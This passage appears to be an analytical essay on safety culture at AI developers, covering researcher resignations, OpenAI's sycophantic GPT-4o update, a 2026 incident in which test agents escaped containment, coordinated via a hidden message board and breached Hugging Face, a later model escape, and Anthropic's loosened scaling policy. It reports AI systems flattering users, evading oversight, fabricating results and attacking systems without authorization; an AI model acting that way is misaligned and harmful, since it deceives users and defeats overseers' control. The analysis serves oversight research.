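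Coxon also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he had been there for only four months and worked on training models, so he might not have noticed if it had. He feared that it would do so later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners", he said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He left two months before his shares would have vested, which makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing.

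Anthropic did not immediately respond to reporters, though it had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension" (Huamani, 2026, *'Gambling with our lives'*). Joe Benton, a safety researcher who still worked there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

David Robinson, who left OpenAI by early October 2026, had written the safety reports for 12 of its launches (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). He argued that the company "thrived by trial and error", releasing products and then fixing what went wrong, and that this approach guarantees failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup stop a single human mistake from causing a disaster.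 OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). When a company grows that fast, few people are left who remember its earlier standards.

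Of the four, Robinson comes closest to accusing his employer of optimism. Leike complained about priorities, Sharma about pressure on people's values, and Coxon, at least in Anthropic's case, about people who knew the danger and carried on. If they are right, the companies are mostly losing people who are unwilling to take the risk. The staff who remain could correctly estimate the danger at 17% and still be readier to accept it, which means a higher threshold for slowing down in the decision rule.

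OpenAI has also dismissed safety staff. In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed allowing pornographic content on ChatGPT. According to CNN's account of the report, OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she called "absolutely false", and denied that her dismissal was connected to issues she had raised. Bot Mutiny noted that the Journal reported later that year that OpenAI had parted with three safety researchers over an alleged leak. Outsiders can't judge these cases well, and a leak may be a good reason to dismiss someone. Whatever the reason, a company becomes more optimistic if it dismisses safety researchers and doesn't replace them with equally worried people.

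### Companies that attract worried people

Some AI companies seem to select for worry. Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter who visited Anthropic in 2023, wrote that "dread was a dominant theme" of his conversations there (quoted in Willison, 2023). After Leike's move, Fortune (2024) suggested that a commitment to safety might help AI companies recruit. Fortune (2025) reported findings from the venture capital firm SignalFire that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. Anthropic had also kept 80% of the people it hired over the previous two years, against 67% at OpenAI. These engineers may have moved for the pay or the products, so the figures don't show that worry drew them.

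Coxon's resignation prompted Anthropic's Evan Hubinger to put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If worried people were leaving Anthropic in large numbers, long-serving staff would probably be less worried than newcomers. But Marks was giving a personal impression, and the pattern may just reflect who founded the company or who feels free to speak.

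In a 2022 AI Impacts survey, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, according to Nolan. The figure was 10% when the question was about people losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's estimate is higher than 5% and covers only ten years, so he is probably more worried than most researchers were. But he is one person whose job is to study the danger, and he gave his estimate four years later, after AI had improved a great deal. A fair comparison would ask a random sample of staff at frontier developers and researchers elsewhere the same question in the same month.

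Optimism about AI's capabilities is different from confidence that it will be safe, and a person who expects very powerful AI soon has more reason to fear it. According to Goldman, prominent outsiders who think the danger is overhyped, such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, were also saying in 2024 that human-level AI was decades away. People who doubt that AI will be powerful have little reason to join a company trying to build it, so frontier developers probably attract people who expect both great benefits and great danger.

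People can worry about AI and still have too much confidence in their own employer. Marks said that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was "trying its best", although it had no plan for aligning superintelligence, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Van den Steen's argument predicts this combination, because someone who thought AI dangerous and Anthropic no better than its rivals would be unlikely to apply there. A company whose staff hold both views may take signs of danger from AI in general seriously and still be slow to conclude that its own next model is dangerous.

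### Should worried researchers leave?

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked researchers at the frontier developers to leave. He admitted that for years he had minimized his colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe his work was harmless. He granted that staff inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public. But he thought the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also had an interest in recruiting these researchers, since he had founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he told readers it needed people like them.

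The usual reply is that if everyone who is worried leaves, only optimists will be left in charge. People made versions of this argument well before Bengio's essay. In the online discussion *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked at OpenAI / Anthropic / Deepmind worked on safety?*, one participant wrote that safety researchers can at least keep track of what the leading companies are doing, and that it seems bad to isolate the people who make AI more powerful from safety concerns.

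In the invented company of 100, this reply is much stronger when many people resign than when a few do. If three of the twenty worried people leave, the average estimate of danger falls only from 5% to 4.6%, and the public may learn a lot from their departure. Coxon's announcement reached more than 100 million views, and within about two days Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". If nearly all twenty leave, those who remain will miss the next warning, unless so many departures at once force the company to stop or slow down. So the worst outcome might be that Bengio's call leads the worried people to leave but doesn't slow the work.

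Departures are especially likely to select for optimism when they are gradual, since a company can replace people who leave one at a time. A group that threatened to leave together would have more power and might not have to go. In 2023, a letter from OpenAI staff showed this power when it helped bring back Sam Altman, though the staff wanted their chief executive back, not slower development.

Employees who leave can also add to the race by starting another company, as former OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic in 2021. In the earlier example, a fifth company raises the risk from 50% to 58% that at least one company will go ahead with a harmful release. A newcomer that is more careful than average adds less risk, but it can bring the total below 50% only by influencing the other companies.

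The reply also assumes that worried people who stay remain worried, and Bengio's own history suggests that they may not. Kokotajlo told Fortune in 2024 that the majority's opinions and employees' incentives shape which views seem reasonable inside a company. Coxon described another possibility in a *Time* interview that Bengio quotes. Some of his colleagues thought there was a decent chance of AI "spiraling out of control" but had resigned themselves to the race, so they focused on trying to make their own work safe. The company then still has people who judge the danger accurately, but that doesn't help it slow down unless they argue for slowing down when the next model is ready.

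## Warnings OpenAI discounted in 2025 and 2026

Worried employees who stay at a company still have to persuade their colleagues when decisions are made. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The company released the update anyway and began withdrawing it four days later.

### An update that flattered its users

The update had made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this partly to a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People often approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI thought this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened another signal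 that kept flattery in check.

Before launching the GPT-4o update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behavior, and the results were generally good. A small number of users also tried the update and seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model said that it "felt" slightly off. No tester named sycophancy as the problem, and several were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it.

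OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and what it called "subjective flags". It chose the numbers and later wrote that this was the wrong call. Like Roger Boisjoly before the *Challenger* launch, the testers could not quantify their concern. OpenAI's rules also put the burden of proof on them. A bad safety test result could block a launch, but those tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, and an odd model personality was not a formal reason to stop a launch.

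The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to flatter would score well because of that fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one update in five is too flattering, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of the flattering updates and 20% of the sound ones. Their unease then raises the probability of a problem from 20% to 43%. If users like 90% of the flattering updates and 70% of the sound ones, their approval raises it slightly further, to 49%. A company that mistakes approval for reassurance, and thinks it three times as likely after a sound update, would cancel out the testers' warning and return to its original estimate of 20%.

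Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and user trials overrule the testers. The newsletter Interconnects was more forgiving, noting that models that feel odd are common in AI development, that it is very hard to tell what is wrong with them, and that relying on testers' impressions feels risky. Both views are reasonable. Choosing between them would require knowing how often OpenAI's testers had felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine, which OpenAI didn't publish.

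Motivated reasoning may have played a part, since a version that users like is also good for business. But an honest mistake about what the user trial measured would explain the decision just as well. The clearer failure is that OpenAI considered only launching or not launching, when it could have delayed the launch briefly and asked the testers to work out what was bothering them.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them and user trials looked good. This changed the burden of proof only for launches, and a year later OpenAI's most serious incident was caused by a model it never intended to launch.

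### Eight weeks in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit security flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent model built only for internal research. The AI agents running on these models were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another, but between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

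On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which together describe what its staff noticed and did.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission | Nobody stopped the activity, which went on until July |
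| June 27 | A security tool flagged a scan of the internal network, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test who were using the message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that an intruder had taken administrator control of an internal service | They opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and blocked the flaw. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7 |
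| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI | Staff investigated and began stopping the ExploitGym tests |
| July 20 | Credentials that the agents had collected matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible, and told the public the next day |

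OpenAI's records contained evidence before anyone looked. The first message on the board dates from May 12, about two weeks before the team noticed it.

### What each group knew

The team that saw the agents in late May knew that an agent was using a message board and that some agents had reached the internet when they should not have. Both facts could be interpreted innocently. OpenAI trains its models to work together in some settings, so messages between agents are not strange in themselves. It also regards reward hacking, in which agents find unintended ways to complete a task, as a constant problem that it mostly manages to patch. To people who deal with such problems every week, this may have looked like another bug.

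Staff across OpenAI may have become used to agents testing their limits, which would be a form of normalization of deviance, but the evidence for this is thin. At NASA, the same engineers judged the O-rings repeatedly, and each acceptance made the next one easier. At OpenAI, different groups seem to have seen the signals, and nothing published shows that one group's decision influenced another's. Another possibility is that the team did not know whom to tell.

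The responders on June 27 investigated better. They started with an alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks a network for ways in, and correctly traced it to agents who were using the message board to move around the network. Then they let the test continue. They most likely reasoned that ExploitGym asks models to hack, so signs of hacking were to be expected. A port sweep is weaker evidence of danger during a hacking test than during a spreadsheet test, but the agents were supposed to attack the targets in the test, and OpenAI's own network was not one of them.

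OpenAI wrote in the technical report that the on-call staff had advised that stopping the run "was not required". If the staff framed the question that way at the time, they put the burden of proof on stopping. But the report was written two months later, so its wording is weak evidence of how they thought. An AI developer also loses little by stopping a test run, because it can start the run again later. Under the decision rule, the responders therefore did not need to think a disaster likely to justify stopping.

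OpenAI wrote that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders" handling the incident on July 5, although responders had understood the board eight days earlier. This structural secrecy was harmful because leaders who knew that the agents were sharing discoveries would have had more reason to doubt that one repair was enough.

Even so, the leaders knew that something in a research environment full of AI agents had taken over a service, and they restarted the tests two days later. They had found a flaw in software made by JFrog, blocked it and reported it to the company. These were sensible steps, but the flaw explained only how the intruder had got in, not why the agents had been trying to get in or what they would do once that route was blocked. Lawrence Mulloy's account of the failed O-ring in 1985 had the same weakness, since it blamed the pressure used in a leak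 test and left the joint itself unexplained. OpenAI's fix lasted about a day. Agents reached the internet again on July 8, when, according to Redwood Research, OpenAI started experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents.

OpenAI had a good reason to want the tests to resume, since it uses them to decide which safeguards a model needs. Stopping them delayed safety work as well as research. Whether a release schedule also influenced the decision is unknown.

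OpenAI's July 17 message to Hugging Face is the easiest of the four decisions to defend, though in retrospect it looks absurd for OpenAI to have asked the victim whether OpenAI had been harmed. OpenAI called the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorization, so anyone reading Hugging Face's announcement would have thought first of human criminals. The people who made contact may also have known nothing about the events of May and June. An honest error is the best explanation, though searching OpenAI's own logs for traffic to Hugging Face would have been an easy precaution.

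After an alert on July 19 pointed to its own systems, OpenAI took only about a day to work out that it had accidentally attacked Hugging Face. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials OpenAI had found and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. The name of OpenAI's server had also turned up in Hugging Face's investigation, so Hugging Face might soon have identified OpenAI without help.

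The agents' activity inside OpenAI, which was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, triggered that alarm. The attack itself set off no alarm at OpenAI. The company learned of the breach a week after it happened, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

### How many alarms were false?

Judging the June 27 decision requires knowing how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, a figure OpenAI has not published. Suppose, using invented numbers, that stopping a test run costs $50,000 and a breach like this one costs $20 million. Staff should then stop the run if more than one in 400 such alerts leads to a breach. If they receive 200 alerts a year and one leads to a breach, stopping every time costs $10 million and saves $20 million. If they receive 2,000 and one leads to a breach, stopping every time costs $100 million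 to save the same $20 million, and the on-call staff were right to carry on despite the breach.

The smaller number seems more plausible for this alert. Port sweeps may be common in a place that tests hacking, but agents cooperating through a hidden channel probably were not, and the staff already knew about the channel when they gave their advice.

OpenAI also reported that the monitoring it now uses, which reads a model's written reasoning as it works, would have caught the relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. A version of this system already existed in 2026. It covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, which the company considered the riskiest settings, but it did not cover the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI had therefore made one important judgment well before May, when it decided which settings did not need monitoring.

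The claim about the new system deserves some caution. While investigating, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to spot the kinds of behavior involved in the incident, so catching that same incident is an easy test. The company also didn't report the system's false alarm rate. A monitor that flagged everything would also have caught the agents, but staff would have stopped reading its alerts after a few weeks.

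OpenAI published dozens of extracts from the agents' reasoning but no messages or recollections from the employees who saw them, so readers also cannot tell what the staff were thinking. A responder may never have considered stopping the test, or may have wanted to stop it but thought a manager would object. The first would fit normalization of deviance or inexperience, and the second would fit organizational silence.

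The missing messages may become public, as Boeing's did. By late August, 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve its documents and Alabama's attorney general had sent a subpoena, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### "Should have" and "could have"

OpenAI published two accounts of the missed warnings on the same day. The summary said that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report said that they "could have". The summary's wording admits fault, but the report's is compatible with everyone having behaved reasonably. Outside lawyers had helped with the response, which may explain the milder wording, though it may also be a slip between drafts. Both sentences begin by appealing to hindsight, which is fair for the July 17 message but less so for June 27, when the responders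 already knew what the agents were doing.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on" several signs. Forlini noticed that OpenAI's report left out the instructions its researchers gave the agents and was less technical than the one Hugging Face had published. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had called in July for "radical transparency" and asked for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defense, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He wanted the law to require companies to publish what engineers had asked of their agents and what the agents did. Delangue had an interest in the outcome because his company had been breached, but this disclosure would have filled some of the gaps in OpenAI's report.

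OpenAI did let three outside researchers spend six days at the company: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and Redwood Research thought this set "an excellent precedent". According to the copy of METR's post on beSpacific (2026), OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the post noted it. METR took no payment for the work (METR, 2026).

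But the agreement covered how the agents behaved, mostly between July 7, when the tests resumed, and July 13. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists what the agreement left out, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how well OpenAI had investigated. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job. The sighting in May, the advice on June 27 and the response to the July 5 incident all came before the period they mostly studied, and the only account of OpenAI's decisions at those points is its own.

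This limits what anyone can conclude about bias. Concealment seems unlikely to explain the main events, because OpenAI volunteered that its own staff had understood the message board in June and carried on, the most embarrassing fact in the timeline. A company with something worse to hide might still have published it, knowing that several states could demand the records. The Decoder reported that METR has since asked for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and study their training data. In this case OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model and barred research access to it, a sensible precaution that also made the model's behavior harder to study.

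### The pause

OpenAI's conduct after July 20 is the best evidence that it does not ignore every warning. It shut down the research model and its offshoots. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its newest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no sum.

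Fortune (2026) described the pause more narrowly, as a halt to some aspects of training while smaller-scale training and testing continued. Besides the breach, OpenAI was also responding to early evidence that Astra, a model it was about to release, might be able to carry out extremely dangerous cyberattacks. It delayed Astra while it strengthened its defenses. So the breach alone might not have produced a pause of this size.

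Still, OpenAI accepted a delay to its largest run once it believed the danger was real, whereas a company driven by escalation of commitment would have tried hard to keep the run on schedule. This suggests that the main failure in May and June was in recognizing the danger. OpenAI might have set its threshold for stopping in roughly the right place but badly misjudged how close it was to that threshold.

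The problem with that argument is that the company's incentives had changed along with the evidence. On July 5 OpenAI had a private warning and stopped its cybersecurity tests for two days. After July 21 it faced a public scandal, an angry victim and requests for documents from state attorneys general. Continuing now carried greater legal and reputational risk, whatever its staff believed about the danger. The later warning was also far stronger, so the two cases don't show whether the evidence or the incentives mattered more.

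OpenAI responded faster to an escape in September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that an internal research model had escaped from a restricted training environment on September 20, that OpenAI's kill switch had failed, and that the company had paused training of its most powerful models. The response took about a week, compared with the eight weeks between the first sighting in May and the end of the earlier tests. OpenAI had since told responders to pause if they could not dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes, and everyone there now knew what an escape could lead to. The faster response suggests that OpenAI had learned from the earlier incident, though the new escape shows that two months of security work had not closed every gap.

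The pauses were also short compared with the pace of releases. Fortune reported that OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, weeks after the first pause. That was the right time to resume if the new safeguards were good enough, but outsiders had little way to check whether they were, because the investigators' agreement also excluded judging OpenAI's planned repairs.

### Other developers looked later

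In the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. Anthropic announced its first three cases on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's admission. Its first search missed the fourth, the January incident, which happened about six months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Anthropic took about seven months to recognize that case, compared with eight weeks at OpenAI. OpenAI's delay is harder to excuse because its staff had watched the agents and, in June, had correctly described what they saw.

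The date of Meta's disclosure doesn't show how long the company had held its evidence. Meta may have searched its records and found an old case after OpenAI's became public, as Anthropic did, which would be late recognition. Or it may have already known and waited until a rival's admission made its own less embarrassing, which would be concealment. Determining which happened would require knowing when Meta's staff understood the incident.

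If the companies did find these cases by searching, the searches were a small burden compared with a pause in training, and the companies could have run them months earlier. But as long as each company believed that its test environments worked, it assumed that unread transcripts showed no problems and had little reason to search them.

According to The Decoder, METR has counted 44 cases of AI agents at the big companies defying their users, escaping from tests or fabricating results. OpenAI's agents were therefore not an isolated case, but the count doesn't measure how common such behavior is, because it omits incidents that nobody noticed. It also omits the number of harmless alerts, so on-call engineers can't use it to decide how often to stop a test.

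## Changes to AI companies' safety thresholds

In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide during a test whether a hidden message board was reason to stop. With a safety framework, a company makes part of such a decision in advance, so staff who later want to continue must break a public promise or change it.

An AI company can change its safety thresholds fairly easily because it wrote them. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, and eight of these included conditions for halting development. Two months later Anthropic, which had published the first framework, dropped its promise to pause. A company may make such a change because it has learned something about the danger or because it has grown used to the danger.

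### A test for drift

Barkett and colleagues compare AI companies with NASA before *Challenger*, with Boeing and its regulator before the 737 MAX crashes, and with the Three Mile Island nuclear plant before its accident. They find the same four mechanisms in all these cases.

| Mechanism | In the accidents | At AI companies, according to Barkett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe | Companies treat tests that might delay a release as friction |
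| False assurance from past success | Each safe flight made the next approval easier | A release without incident seems to validate both the model and the tests |
| Structural secrecy | Three Mile Island's operators handled small faults with workarounds they did not report | Testers record problems but may lack the authority to change a release |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the regulator's checking | Companies write, run and enforce their own safety tests |

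The last comparison is the loosest. The aviation regulator had independence to lose, while AI companies have tested themselves from the start.

Barkett and colleagues admit they have no "smoking gun", because the full record of this kind of drift exists only after a disaster. Their cases, like those in other studies of drift, can't show how often it ends badly. Engineers could measure an eroded O-ring, but a worrying behavior in an AI model may be hard to tell from a normal one. AI companies also worry about catastrophe far more openly than NASA or Boeing did. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness doesn't help if the organization stays the same, but they concede this is easier to assert than to verify.

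Their timing test distinguishes learning, which follows safety information, from drift, which follows competitors' moves. They also predict that drift will make the wording more permissive and entrench clauses about competitors, while learning will qualify or strengthen the thresholds.

The timing part of the test is weak because competitors release things so often. If they make one notable release a month on average, there is a 63% chance that one came in the month before any given revision, whatever prompted the revision. Even if every drifting revision followed a competitor's release within a month, finding such a release would multiply the odds of drift by only about 1.6. The content part is more useful, though "qualified" could describe almost any change to a threshold.

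### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. The company promised to pause scaling or delay new models whenever it could not meet the safety procedures for the level it was reaching. It also said that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, Anthropic called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

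The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 the company widened this exception. The version in force in May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still committed the company to pausing training until the required security was in place. But under a footnote, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

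On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the promise with a new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry measures "unilaterally". It now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has catastrophic risk under control, in which case it will delay until it matches them.

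These conditions don't cover a careless rival close behind, which may be the most likely case. They are also hard to meet. If four careful rivals were close behind and Anthropic had a 70% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have evidence about all four only 24% of the time. The old rule favored caution when the danger was uncertain, but the new one releases Anthropic from its promise to delay when it is unsure about its competitors. Anthropic has trouble observing both its lead and its rivals' safety measures, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

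Anthropic's main reason for changing its safety thresholds was that a careful developer that paused alone would let the least careful ones set the pace. Anthropic (2026) also said that its tests were more ambiguous than it had expected, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards. It cited a RAND report which found that security able to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

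Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy and had pushed for it for about a year, described it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) as mainly "learning from design flaws". One flaw he cited was that the old policy had concentrated effort on preventing the theft of models, perhaps at the expense of ordinary security across the company. But Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. The company's explanations therefore fall on both sides of Barkett's test.

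Outsiders disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. He added in a second essay on the policy that people had relied on those promises when making important decisions. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, were at first rather negative because they worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks and that other companies would use the change as an excuse. They came to prefer an honest statement of what Anthropic would do over a promise it probably would not have kept. Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies, but he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

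### Was dropping the promise reasonable?

The decision rule supports part of Anthropic's case. Suppose extra safeguards cost 1 unit, a long pause costs 20, and either would avert a loss of 100 if the model is dangerous. The safeguards are then worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 1%, and the pause only if it is above 20%. A developer that can't rule out danger, and puts the chance at 10%, should add the safeguards and keep working.

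But the higher safety levels were meant for more dangerous models. If the harm is 1,000 instead of 100, a pause becomes worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds 2%, and the same developer should stop. It should continue only if it believes its rivals would cause most of the harm anyway, so that pausing would avert, for example, only 100 of the 1,000. The decision to continue in this example therefore depends almost entirely on the argument about competitors and very little on the ambiguity of the tests.

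That puts the February revision on the competitive side of the test, but it doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic was biased. Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons, so the revision looks more like a considered gamble, or a sound judgment about what pausing alone would achieve, than normalization of deviance. Barkett's test has no separate category for a company that sees the danger clearly but loosens its rules because of competitors.

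The new policy makes it somewhat harder for Anthropic to take risks without disclosing them. The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and its riskier internal ones, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it goes ahead largely because competitors pose the same danger, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on policy, must approve the report. Williams and Freund welcomed the reports but noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

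### Limits that moved when models reached them

The pause was the largest of many changes. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, lists six smaller changes that loosened or narrowed a requirement.

| Date | Earlier rule | Later rule | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Retest a model after three months of improvements | Retest after six months | Three months led to hurried tests |
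| October 2024 | Keep a sixfold margin below a danger threshold | Make an informal forecast | Nobody could estimate the margin precisely |
| March 2025 | Define tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one | Reconsider the thresholds whenever safeguards improve | The old rule added needless complexity |
| May 2025 | Guard models against skilled insiders, except those working for a state | Skilled insiders fall outside the standard | Too few employees could steal a model to change the risk much |
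| May 2026 | Act when AI significantly helps expert teams make new biological weapons | Act when AI can stand in for a world-leading specialist | The new wording tracks the threat better |
| July 2026 | Unclear whether an AI-driven speedup counts if overall progress is steady | It does not count | The threshold is meant to catch runaway self-improvement |

The October 2024 changes most resemble what happened with the O-rings. Anthropic reports in its public log of revisions (2026) that it finished its latest tests three days late and did not design one set of tests to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, then relaxed both rules. Still, three days is a trivial delay, rushing tests to meet a deadline may make them less informative, and Anthropic disclosed the lapses itself.

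Two other changes came shortly before Anthropic applied the rules they altered. Anthropic excluded skilled insiders from its stricter security standard on May 14, 2025, and began applying the standard later that month. Karnofsky writes that some staff had thought the standard covered even technical employees with authorized access to the models, a level of protection he considered unrealistic in the time available. The July 2026 change came weeks before the August risk report, in which Anthropic judged that it had not yet reached a twofold speedup.

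People learn most about a rule when they first have to apply it, so honest learning would also lead to revisions then. But if learning were the whole explanation, some of those revisions should have made the limits stricter. Anthropic did tighten other parts of its policy. It added a threshold in 2024 for AI that speeds up AI research and another in 2025 for AI that helps state weapons programs, and in April 2026 it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews. Since 2025, however, it has mostly added provisions on disclosure and oversight, while removing provisions on when it must stop.

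Anthropic has also narrowed its commitment to share risk reports internally. Until July 2026 it promised to show the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a lightly redacted version. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. These are ordinary reasons, but fewer people can now notice if a redaction hides something important, which is how structural secrecy usually begins.

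### When tests cannot rule out danger

Under a threshold Anthropic set in 2023, a model counted as showing early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without help if it completed half of a listed set of tasks. The next year the company dropped such fixed tests because they could miss new dangers or set off warnings too early. Instead, staff had to write an argument that a model was far enough below each threshold, and the chief executive and another senior official decided whether the argument was good enough. If it wasn't, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

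This rule put the burden of proof on those who said that a model was safe. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer argue convincingly that the model would not help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon, so the rule led it to apply its stricter safeguards as a precaution. Nine months later, according to Karnofsky, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. It had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. If the burden of proof had been on those warning of danger, as it was on the night before the *Challenger* launch, the ambiguity would have been a reason to keep the old safeguards.

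Anthropic said it had put the safeguards in place "at reasonable costs", and Karnofsky believes the policy led the company to build better defenses against misuse than it otherwise would have. He is less sure that they were worth all the effort. The case shows that a framework can change a company's conduct when the evidence is uncertain, but not that it would do so if the safeguards were much more burdensome.

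Models' research ability proved harder to judge. The old policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". For its recent models, these assessments had included asking its own researchers whether the model could do a junior colleague's job.

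Staff know more about the work than any test can show, but a survey of them provides less evidence than the number of answers suggests. Suppose that nine researchers each have a 70% chance of being right. The majority will be wrong about 10% of the time if their errors are independent, but 30% of the time if they all make the same errors, as if the company had asked only one person. People who work on the same model at the same company, and have the same reasons to hope for a particular answer, probably make many of the same errors.

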